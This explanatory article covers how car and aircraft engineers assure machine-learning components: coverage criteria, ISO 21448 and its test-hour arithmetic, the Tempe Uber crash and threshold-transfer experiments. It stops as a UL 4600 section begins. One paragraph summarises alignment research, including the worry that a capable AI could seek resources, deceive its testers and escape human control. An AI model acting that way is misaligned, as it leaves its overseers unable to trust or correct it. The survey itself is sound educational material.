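# How car and aircraft engineers assure machine learning, and why frontier AI alignment developed apart from it

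## Why learned components did not fit existing safety practice

Safety assurance means showing that a car or an aircraft is acceptably safe before it enters service. The established methods for software depend on programmers writing code to meet stated requirements. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, instead gets its behaviour from training on example data, and nobody writes that behaviour down. Since about 2016, vehicle and aircraft engineers have built standards, guidance and argument methods for such components. The main ones are ISO 21448, UL 4600, AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and the machine learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Over the same years, another research field grew up around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. This field studies alignment, which means making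 an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. The two groups had little to do with each other, at least until recently.

The engineers began with decades of safety practice behind them. Regulators trusted their standards, and the standards worked. Learned components broke the assumptions underneath.

### Hazards, risk and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No vehicle has zero risk, so engineers decide how much is tolerable and assign an integrity level, which grades how much rigour the risk requires. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, has four such grades, from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D. A car maker derives the grade from the severity of the possible injury, how often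 the dangerous situation occurs and how well a driver could still control it. Aircraft engineers use design assurance levels, which run from E, for functions with no effect on safety, to A, the strictest.

Aviation also sets numerical limits on risk. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), publishes them for large aeroplanes in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which sorts failures by their worst effect and sets a maximum probability for each class.

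| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
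| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours means one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers can't confirm it by flying one aeroplane. They calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and the way backups combine. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

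This arithmetic suits things that wear out or break, such as pumps. A programming mistake, by contrast, is in every copy from the first day and shows up whenever certain inputs trigger it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to testing flight software, says that the usual statistical methods of quality control do not carry over from physical devices to software. Testing every possible state of a complex system is also infeasible. So the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more of this work the developer must do. A level A program therefore comes with a record of very strict development rather than a measured failure rate of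 one in a billion.

### How ISO 26262 and DO-178C build confidence

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, which European and American regulators both accept as a way to comply with the law. It lists objectives for each stage of development, with more objectives at higher assurance levels. Developers refine what the system must do into software requirements, refine those into more detailed requirements, and write code from the result. They record the links between these stages in both directions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, explains that the purpose is to ensure that each line of code on board has a requirement that justifies it.

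Testers then write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, because someone who derives tests from the code will tend to take whatever it does as correct. But tests written this way aren't designed to find code that a programmer added without a requirement. So the testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that ran during the tests. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the tests show that the intended functions work, and the coverage figure gives some confidence that there are no unintended ones.

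Coverage comes in grades. Take a line of code that applies the brakes if the camera reports an obstacle or the radar reports one.

- Statement coverage, for levels A to C, needs every statement to run at least once.
- Decision coverage, for levels A and B, also needs the whole condition to come out both true and false. Two tests will do: camera yes and radar no, then both no. Code that ignored the radar altogether would pass both.
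- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A only, needs each input to change the outcome by itself. A third test, with camera no and radar yes, exposes the code that ignores the radar.

MC/DC is a compromise. For a decision with *n* inputs it needs at least *n* + 1 tests, where trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. That matters in practice, because a count of the logic in five level A systems turned up two expressions with between 36 and 76 conditions. With 36 independent inputs, every combination comes to about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC can manage with 37. (The tutorial covers DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, which kept these three measures.)

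ISO 26262 follows the same pattern but has less legal force, since car makers adopt it voluntarily while aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before they can sell anything. The standard aims for functional safety, which *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. Engineers draw its software process as a V. Safety requirements become an architecture and then code down the left arm, and tests going up the right arm check each level against the one opposite. According to NASA, testing at ASIL D, the standard's strictest level, also includes modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA has a similar rule for its own most critical software.

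### The same rules applied to a pedestrian detector

A car's emergency brake might rely on one camera and a neural network. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, multiplies them by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this over many layers, then outputs boxes around the people in the image. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's boxes mostly match the labels on a set of images.

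The first problem arises at the top of the V, where engineers write the requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), an early study of machine learning under the standard, asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The definition "a person on foot" excludes wheelchair users, and it doesn't settle whether to count a man pushing a bicycle, a child in a carnival costume or a pair of legs below a van door. Some properties can be written as rules. For example, the study suggests that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so software can reject taller detections. Such rules only exclude extreme cases, and the software has to learn the rest of the concept from examples.

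When engineers define a task with example images, the images become part of the specification. Vidot and colleagues describe a runway detector for which engineers collect millions of pictures, counting on the data to fill in what the written requirements could not. But if the images are the specification, a pedestrian detector that misses wheelchair users because the images contain none still meets its specification. Engineers need an independent description of the task to call the data wrong, and they used data because they didn't have one.

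Training a network does not count as testing it, even though training repeatedly checks the network against examples. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a trained model is correct by construction on its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its results there do not show how it will perform on the road.

In ordinary code, an engineer can trace the line that applies the brakes to the requirement behind it. Nobody can do that for a weight in a neural network, because training sets all the weights together, and any one of them may affect the response to pedestrians, lamp posts and shadows. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing can no longer show that the implementation is complete. It also cannot show that the network contains nothing extra, which is probably the worse loss for safety.

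Coverage does not show whether a neural network has been tested adequately. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. Ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs, but a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, and only the numbers change. A pedestrian detector could therefore reach 100% coverage with one photograph of an empty road, without being tested on any images of pedestrians.

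A further difficulty is that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. It applies if the camera cable breaks, but not if the camera, the chip and the program all work as built and the network still misses a woman in a dark coat. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the standard does not cover a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings. ISO 21448 took up that problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

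Learned components also do not fit the division between parts that fail at a rate and programs that contain mistakes. A detector's errors are design errors, present in every car that carries the same weights. But they also resemble a failure rate, because even a good detector gets some share of images wrong, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* notes that the ISO 26262 process does not focus on measuring or reducing error rates. A detector that errs on one image in a million, at 30 images a second, makes a mistake about every nine hours. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, since the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But the mistakes will not be independent. If a pedestrian looks unusual enough for the detector to miss them in one image, it will quite likely miss them in the next, so an engineer cannot multiply the small probabilities together as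 they could for two pumps that fail independently.

Training the pedestrian detector involves chance, but once the engineers freeze its weights, the same image always gives the same boxes. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise say that the outputs of airborne networks are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on aviation certification and AI governance, makes the common complaint that repeatable testing breaks down because the output of AI systems is non-deterministic by design. That may be true of a chatbot that picks its words partly at random. Engineers can still repeat a test on the detector, but they can no longer trace a requirement to the behaviour by reading the code, and have only a statistical link between the two.

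### Two inventories from 2021

Aviation dealt with the problem in its usual manner, by forming a committee. EUROCAE and SAE International, the bodies that write many of the industry's standards in Europe and America, set up a joint working group in 2019. By early 2021 it had more than 500 members, among them staff of the regulators, as Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, told an AI conference. (They too used pedestrian detection as their example of a task that is hard to specify.)

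The group's first product was a gap analysis known as the Statement of Concerns. It came out that spring in two editions, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), with the number AIR6988, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), with the number ER-022. Its conclusion, as Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported it for the trade press, was that the existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the gaps under six heads:

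- The existing standards for systems, software and hardware make no provision for specifications that come from data, or for the uncertainty that follows.
- Development from data upsets the capture of requirements, the tracing and the explicit description of a design.
- The quality of the model depends on the training data, and holes in the data can turn into unintended behaviour.
- Conventional checks are poor at predicting or detecting such behaviour.
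- Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the system does.
- The rest of the aircraft is deterministic, and its safety analysis has to absorb a component that comes with probabilities attached.

A French-led group published a longer inventory at almost the same moment. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, wrote for DEEL, a research programme on dependable and explainable learning based in Toulouse and Quebec. Their group brought in people from Airbus, Renault, Continental, Thales and the railway company SNCF, so the white paper covers cars, trains and aircraft together. It names seven challenges. Four of them overlap heavily with the Statement of Concerns: specifiability (whether a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely), data quality and representativeness, explainability, and verifiability. The other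 three are more particular:

- Probabilistic assessment means putting a defensible number on how often the model will be wrong.
- Robustness has a local sense, that similar inputs get equivalent responses, and a global one, that the system still performs its function when inputs are abnormal or unknown.
- Resilience is the ability to keep operating after an error or fault has occurred.

The white paper also separates three sources of error that a single test score combines. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship between images and pedestrians. The training images are only a sample of the world, so the best model for the sample may not be the best model overall. The training algorithm may stop at a mediocre solution when a better one exists. The first problem calls for a more expressive model, the second for more or better data, and the third for better optimisation.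 For the pedestrian detector, the limited sample is presumably the worst of the three, because dangerous cases are rare and a fleet may drive a long way without photographing one.

Delseny and colleagues also asked which properties a learned system would need in order to be certifiable, regardless of how it was developed. The FAA had been experimenting with a similar approach for ordinary systems since 2016, using three "overarching properties". The definition of the intended function must be right, the implementation must be correct, and any part of the implementation that the intended function does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. All three are hard to establish for the pedestrian detector, and the last is almost impossible to apply as worded because engineers cannot tell which parts of a network are surplus.

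This agreement carries somewhat less weight than the number of documents suggests, because the aviation texts come in part from one circle. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus co-chaired the joint working group, contributed to the DEEL white paper and co-wrote the survey with Vidot. However, the car studies of 2017 and 2018 had already found the same faults in a different standard, and the faults follow from how networks work, so there is little room for dispute about them. The DEEL paper and the survey narrow the problem because they cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. A network that kept learning in flight would raise harder questions. Neither the paper nor the survey supplied a finished method, which was left to later work such as EASA's learning assurance and the joint standard ED-324.

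### Operational design domain and safety case

Two older ideas became more important once requirements alone were no longer enough. The first is the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as which roads, weather, speeds or airspace. Delseny and colleagues quote a clear example, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping adopted in June 2020. It allowed the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and only up to 60 km/h. This avoids most of the pedestrian problem by keeping the car where pedestrians should not be. A city car has to drive near pedestrians, so its domain is used instead to judge whether the data are adequate. If the domain includes night and rain, the images must include enough of both. Vidot and colleagues identify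 the difficulty as describing the domain thoroughly enough and then showing that the data represent it. The domain also limits what any test result can support, since good performance in daylight is little evidence of good performance in fog.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on city streets below 50 km/h. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the test images represent those streets, that the detector finds a stated share of the people in them, and that a radar detects enough of the people it misses. Each claim needs its own evidence. DO-178C lists its objectives in advance, whereas the author of a safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. That is attractive when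 nobody yet knows what the right list would be. European railways have long used safety cases. An independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before the operator can apply for approval, and may attach conditions to the system's use. The method also has critics, and their objections extend to self-driving vehicles on public roads, because UL 4600 requires a safety case for them.

### What alignment research studies

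Engineers worry that a detector will be bad at finding pedestrians, whereas researchers who work on aligning frontier models worry about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a survey of the wider field, sets out the reasoning. As AI systems become able to pursue long-range goals without supervision, those goals may conflict with human interests, because the training rewarded the wrong behaviour or because the system learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A system with such goals might gather resources or influence for itself, and people could lose control of it. It might also deceive its testers, so many researchers think that watching behaviour will not be enough and try to work out what happens inside the network (interpretability). Others study how people can supervise a system that knows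 more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, the system defends its answer against another AI, often a copy of itself, and a human picks the winner. Much of this research takes place inside the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the rest in universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes.

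## ISO 21448: hazards that arise when nothing has broken

ISO 21448 covers the dangers that ISO 26262 leaves out, those that arise even when every part works as built. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, as when the designers of a braking system never considered wheelchair users, or a limit in performance, as when a camera sees too little at night. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

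### Ten years of drafting

Work on the standard began in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the German Aerospace Center. In January 2019 ISO published a 54-page early version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full standard. Two years later ISO (2021) put a much longer draft to a vote of its members, and it published the full 181-page standard in June 2022. The 2022 edition covers every level of driving automation, from driver assistance (level 1) to a car that drives itself everywhere (level 5), and has reworked definitions and a new clause on watching for problems once customers are using the function.

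Like ISO 26262, the standard is voluntary, but regulators have given it some force. Putze and colleagues note that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. German rules for autonomous vehicles go further and accept compliance with the standard as proof that a safety assessment meets the state of the art.

ISO is preparing a second edition. The revision began on 14 October 2025 under the working group that wrote the 2021 draft, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, which also lists ISO's projects. That is an early stage, so the 2022 edition will probably remain in force for some time.

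### The causal chain and the crash in Tempe

ISO describes harm as the result of a chain of events. A triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates a functional insufficiency. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, which creates a hazard, and in some situations the hazard leads to harm. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is inaccurate detection, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

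A fatal crash in March 2018, ten months before ISO published the first version of the standard, shows the whole chain. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The software classed her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It never classed her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

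The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the maximum braking Uber allowed could not prevent the crash, and the design ruled out emergency braking that would only make the crash less severe. Uber relied on the human operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

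The NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by the broadcaster KQED, found that the driving system was operating normally, with "no faults or diagnostic messages". The final report found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The investigators did not use ISO's vocabulary, but their findings closely match what ISO 21448 covers, which is hazards that arise without a malfunction.

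| Link in the chain | Meaning | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit in performance | The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software could not classify Herzberg correctly |
| Triggering condition | The circumstance that activates the insufficiency | A person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk |
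| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does as a result | The car did not brake for her |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm that this creates | A possible collision at about 40 mph |
| Harm | Injury to people | Herzberg's death |

Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB as saying that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which was a gap in the specification. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the sensors were good enough, and the fault lay mostly in what the engineers had prepared the software to handle.

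ISO's model also covers the operator's phone use, as indirect misuse, which means using a system in an unintended way that leaves people less able to correct its errors. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway system in a city, can itself trigger hazardous behaviour. If designers could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, a failure to prevent or detect it counts as a further functional insufficiency. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator and could review the recordings afterwards, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

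The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. A SOTIF analysis would start with the car's failure to brake and treat the operator as a safeguard that didn't work. Starting with the car is more useful to engineers because they can change it, whereas people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. The standard would not have applied even if it had existed, since it covers functions in series-production vehicles and Uber's was a test car.

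Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that the standard has no concept for errors that unfold over time, which is a weakness when it is applied to learned components. Missing an obstacle in one image does little harm, but if a detector keeps missing it as the car approaches, the car will be too close to stop in time. They propose that engineers specify dangerous patterns of error, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. Such a rule would suit the Tempe crash, where more than four seconds passed between the car detecting Herzberg and recognising that it would hit her.

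### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, an adult crossing an empty street at noon is probably known and harmless. A person stepping out from behind a van at dusk may be known and hazardous, which is Area 2 in the 2021 draft. Area 3 holds the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The remaining area holds scenarios nobody has thought of but the car would handle well.

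Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can redesign the car to handle the scenarios in Area 2. They have to search for the scenarios in Area 3, and each one they find moves into Area 2, where they can deal with it. They can never show that Area 3 is empty, so they try to show that any scenarios that remain there cause harm rarely enough.

The clauses of the standard organise this work, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, lay out:

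- Clause 5: engineers specify the function and its design.
- Clause 6: they identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which state how much remaining risk counts as reasonable.
- Clause 7: they search for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause each hazardous behaviour, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable.
- Clause 8: if it is not, they improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or guard against misuse. Then they start again at clause 5.
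- Clause 9: they plan the testing and set validation targets, such as a number of hours without a given error, to argue that the car meets the acceptance criteria.
- Clause 10: they test the known hazardous scenarios, first on the sensors, planning software and brakes separately and then on the whole system.
- Clause 11: they look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving a fleet for a long time in real traffic, and estimate the risk that remains.

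Clause 12 then covers the decision to release the function, and clause 13 covers monitoring in the field.

ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to choose an acceptance criterion. They can argue that the new system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. They can also argue that reducing the risk further would be impracticable, or compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

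Putze and colleagues find little in these clauses that binds a manufacturer. Statements with "shall", which mark a requirement, appear only in the short and rather abstract objectives of each clause. Engineers may assess every risk in clauses 6, 7 and 9 in words, without calculating any. Clause 6 also drops most of the grading in ISO 26262. It rates severity and controllability only as zero or more than zero, and it leaves out exposure, the chance of being in a situation where the behaviour is dangerous. Putze and colleagues call this a step backwards and say the standard gives no general reason for it.

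### From a tolerable rate of harm to a number of test hours

A manufacturer that does want numbers can follow a worked example in Annex C.2, in which a car's automatic emergency braking system brakes needlessly and the car behind may run into it. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, and can add a safety factor.

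Suppose that this yields a tolerable rate of harm, *A*. Engineers could drive until they had shown that injuries are rarer than *A*, but injuries are so rare that this would take far too long. Most unwanted braking hurts nobody, so they count the braking itself. For one braking event to cause harm, three further things have to happen. Another car must be close behind (exposure), its driver must fail to avoid the collision (failed control), and the collision must be bad enough to injure someone (severity). If *R* is the rate of unwanted braking, then

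*A* = *R* × *P*(exposure) × *P*(failed control) × *P*(severity)

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Dividing *A* by the three probabilities gives the tolerable value of *R*.

The number of test hours follows from a standard model of rare events, the Poisson distribution. If unwanted braking occurs independently and at a constant rate *R*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*RT*). A car that only just fails the criterion should have little chance of getting through the test by luck. For 95% confidence, engineers set that chance at 5%. In general,

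*T* = −ln(1 − confidence) / *R*

In an invented example, the tolerable rate of harm is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one injury in 100 million hours, and the probabilities are 0.05 for exposure, 0.1 for failed control and 0.2 for severity. Their product is 0.001, so the car may brake without cause 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes −ln(0.05), or about 3, times as long, so the test needs about 300,000 hours without a single unwanted braking. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would finish in 300 days. Without the three probabilities, the same fleet would need 300 million hours, or about 820 years.

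| Change to the invented example | Tolerable unwanted brakings per hour | Hours needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Exposure is 0.1, not 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |
| Nobody can avoid the collision (failed control is 1) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| No probabilities used | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The saving comes entirely from the three probabilities, so any error in them carries through to the result. The saving also shrinks as cars take over more of the driving, because the driver can still prevent the harm from many hazards in a driver assistance system, and a fully automated car has no such driver. Betschinske and colleagues report that the hours derived this way become unfeasible at higher levels of automation.

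The test is also harder to pass than it looks from the formula. One unwanted braking means failure, and engineers cannot keep driving until the average improves, because that would give a bad car extra chances to pass. If they planned from the outset to allow one unwanted braking, they would need about 474,000 hours. Even a car that brakes without cause half as often as allowed would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without doing so. To pass nine times in ten, it would have to brake without cause about 28 times less often than allowed. If the engineers change the software after a failure, they have to start a new test.

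Annex C also lets engineers shorten the test by estimating separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the car fails when it does. In another invented example, suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 100 hours, and that the car may fail to brake in one such encounter in 10,000. That is one failure in a million hours, which would take 3 million hours of ordinary driving to demonstrate. But about 37,000 encounters without a failure would establish the failure rate per encounter at 97.5% confidence. If the engineers also establish the frequency of encounters at 97.5% confidence, the combined result holds with at least 95% confidence.

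Betschinske and colleagues compared ten such ways of reducing test driving. Several have potential, but each has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none can fully replace road tests.

A target of this kind limits only one type of error, and engineers can reduce false braking by making the car slower to brake. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had done something similar with a feature called action suppression, which delayed planned braking for one second to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. In Tempe, that delay took up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash. A low rate of false braking is therefore reassuring only if there is also a limit on missed obstacles.

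### Circular definitions and missing terms

Putze and colleagues examined whether an engineer could carry out this kind of calculation from the text of the standard, and found problems in both the vocabulary and the mathematics. The vocabulary is circular. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The diagrams in ISO 21448 suggest that functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions cause hazardous behaviour, which may then lead to a hazard, but the definitions of the other three terms all depend on hazardous behaviour. As a result, the standard does not clearly define SOTIF itself.

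A simple proposed fix is to define a hazard as a potential source of harm, whatever its cause, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The other definitions then depend on the meaning of harm, which ISO 26262 defines as physical injury or damage to people's health.

The mathematical faults matter more, because they can make an unsafe car look safe. The formula in Annex C.2 allows for only one hazardous behaviour, but the same injury usually has several possible causes. Putze and colleagues give the example of sheets of ice on a lorry's roof. A self-driving car may follow too closely because it has not noticed the ice, or it may notice the ice falling and swerve dangerously. Either mistake could lead to the ice hitting the car and injuring the people inside. If engineers found ten hazardous behaviours that could cause the same injury and allowed each the full 10⁻⁸ per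 hour, the total could reach ten times the tolerable rate.

Their replacement adds up the routes. For each combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, engineers multiply four probabilities:

- that the triggering condition occurs;
- that the car then behaves hazardously;
- that this leads to the hazardous event;
- that the event causes harm.

The sum over all combinations is an upper limit on the probability of harm, because it counts some cases twice when routes overlap. This assumes that the engineers have identified every route, so the sum cannot account for the unknown scenarios in Area 3. Each probability must also be conditional on every earlier step in the chain. The annex's formula makes severity depend only on failed control, although a collision after hard braking may well injure people differently from one after a swerve.

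Putze and colleagues also object that the annex takes its probabilities as "known from field data", as if they were the same for every car. An automated car's behaviour affects which situations it meets. One that favours motorways, or that may operate only in traffic jams, will be behind lorries more often than average. In the invented example above, if the car brakes without cause mainly in dense traffic, another car will nearly always be close behind. Exposure might then be 0.5 instead of 0.05, which would raise the required 300,000 hours to 3 million. Engineers therefore have to justify each probability for the particular system they are testing.

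Annex C is only guidance, which manufacturers don't have to follow. Betschinske and colleagues restate the objections and still rate the method highly, provided that engineers check their assumptions and document the evidence. Their rating seems reasonable for emergency braking, which acts only briefly and leaves the choice of route to the driver, but it is less convincing for a car that drives itself all day.

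A further objection, which mathematics cannot fix, is that ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, so its definitions do not distinguish what the engineers wanted from what they wrote down. Putze and colleagues note that society's demands, the engineers' intentions and the specification can all differ. Alignment researchers call this problem goal misspecification.

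Nothing published about the revision addresses any of this. ISO's page for the new edition repeats the 2022 scope word for word, but a scope statement would not show changes to the definitions or to Annex C, so the working group may be correcting both.

### Evidence from one condition, used in another

Both the hours in Annex C and the split calculation assume the test conditions resemble those the car will meet. But a SOTIF analysis has to cover each triggering condition, including rare ones such as heavy rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether evidence from one condition holds in another.

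Patel and Jung studied networks that find cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each detector combined four networks trained separately on the same data. When the networks placed a car in different positions, or gave a low confidence score that it was there, the detector could reject the detection as too uncertain. Patel and Jung set the rejection threshold so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a chosen share of the accepted detections were wrong. Their main limit was 1%, but they also tried 5% and 10% to see where the test could give a conclusive result.

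They then applied each threshold unchanged in a different condition, moving between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. Each transfer had three main possible results: the data could show that the detector still met the limit, show that it no longer did, or be inconclusive.

The results depended on what Patel and Jung counted as one piece of evidence. When they counted each lidar frame separately, the data were enough to decide 168 of 240 outcomes. But successive frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same place, so they are not independent. When they instead counted each continuous recording as one piece of evidence, the data were enough to decide only 5 of the 240, all of them passes at the loosest limit, 10%.

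The minimum amount of data follows from the same reasoning as the 300,000 hours. To show that a limit of 1% holds, engineers need at least 299 independent recordings without any error to choose the threshold, and at least 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, 24 of them in daylight rain, and the KITTI set has only 45. Engineers need recordings from hundreds of separate occasions in each condition, on different roads and days, but the recordings can be short. At 20 seconds each, the length of a nuScenes recording, 368 recordings total about two hours of driving.

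The results by frame are weaker evidence, but they show how a transfer can go wrong. At the 1% limit, one threshold failed consistently when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, and some failed after a change of distance. At the 10% limit, some thresholds failed in most trials when moved to far objects or into rain. In one comparison, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections actually improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. An engineer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. (The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so the rain itself may not be to blame.)

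Transferred thresholds that still met the 1% limit each kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the car's planning software would never have received most of the vehicles the detector had found. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

They tested one type of network on one class of object, and other parts of the car might catch a detector's mistakes before they became dangerous. Even so, their conclusion applies more widely. Engineers should not treat a result from clear weather as evidence of performance in rain until they have tested in rain, and they should report how many independent recordings they used and how many correct detections remained. If a safety analysis lists dozens of triggering conditions, each will need its own recordings.

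### What the standard leaves out

ISO 21448 excludes several kinds of danger, mostly because other standards cover them. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks. Other standards cover injuries that the technology causes directly, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. ISO 21448 also exempts functions, such as airbags, that have well-established methods of design and testing. It doesn't count damage to property as harm.

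The standard also excludes deliberate misuse, which it calls "feature abuse". The 2021 draft's example is a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool a system that checks for real ones. The standard does cover a driver who falls asleep while supervising a driving assistant, because designers can foresee this and the driver does not intend it. The distinction is awkward in practice because designers can also foresee a trick like the fake hand once it becomes popular.

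Attacks on a learned component do not fit the division well. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign so that a neural network misreads it is exploiting a performance limit without breaking into the car's computers. Performance limits are the subject of ISO 21448, but the attack is deliberate, which would seem to put it outside the standard.

The standard also contains little about how to build a learned component. The 2021 draft covered machine learning in about six pages of an annex, and ISO later published a separate document on the subject, ISO/PAS 8800.

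## UL 4600: a required safety case, and the record of robotaxis on the road

ISO 21448 lets carmakers decide how to present their evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires them to put all of it into one safety case, including any work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle and prescribes no sensors or design. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead author, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

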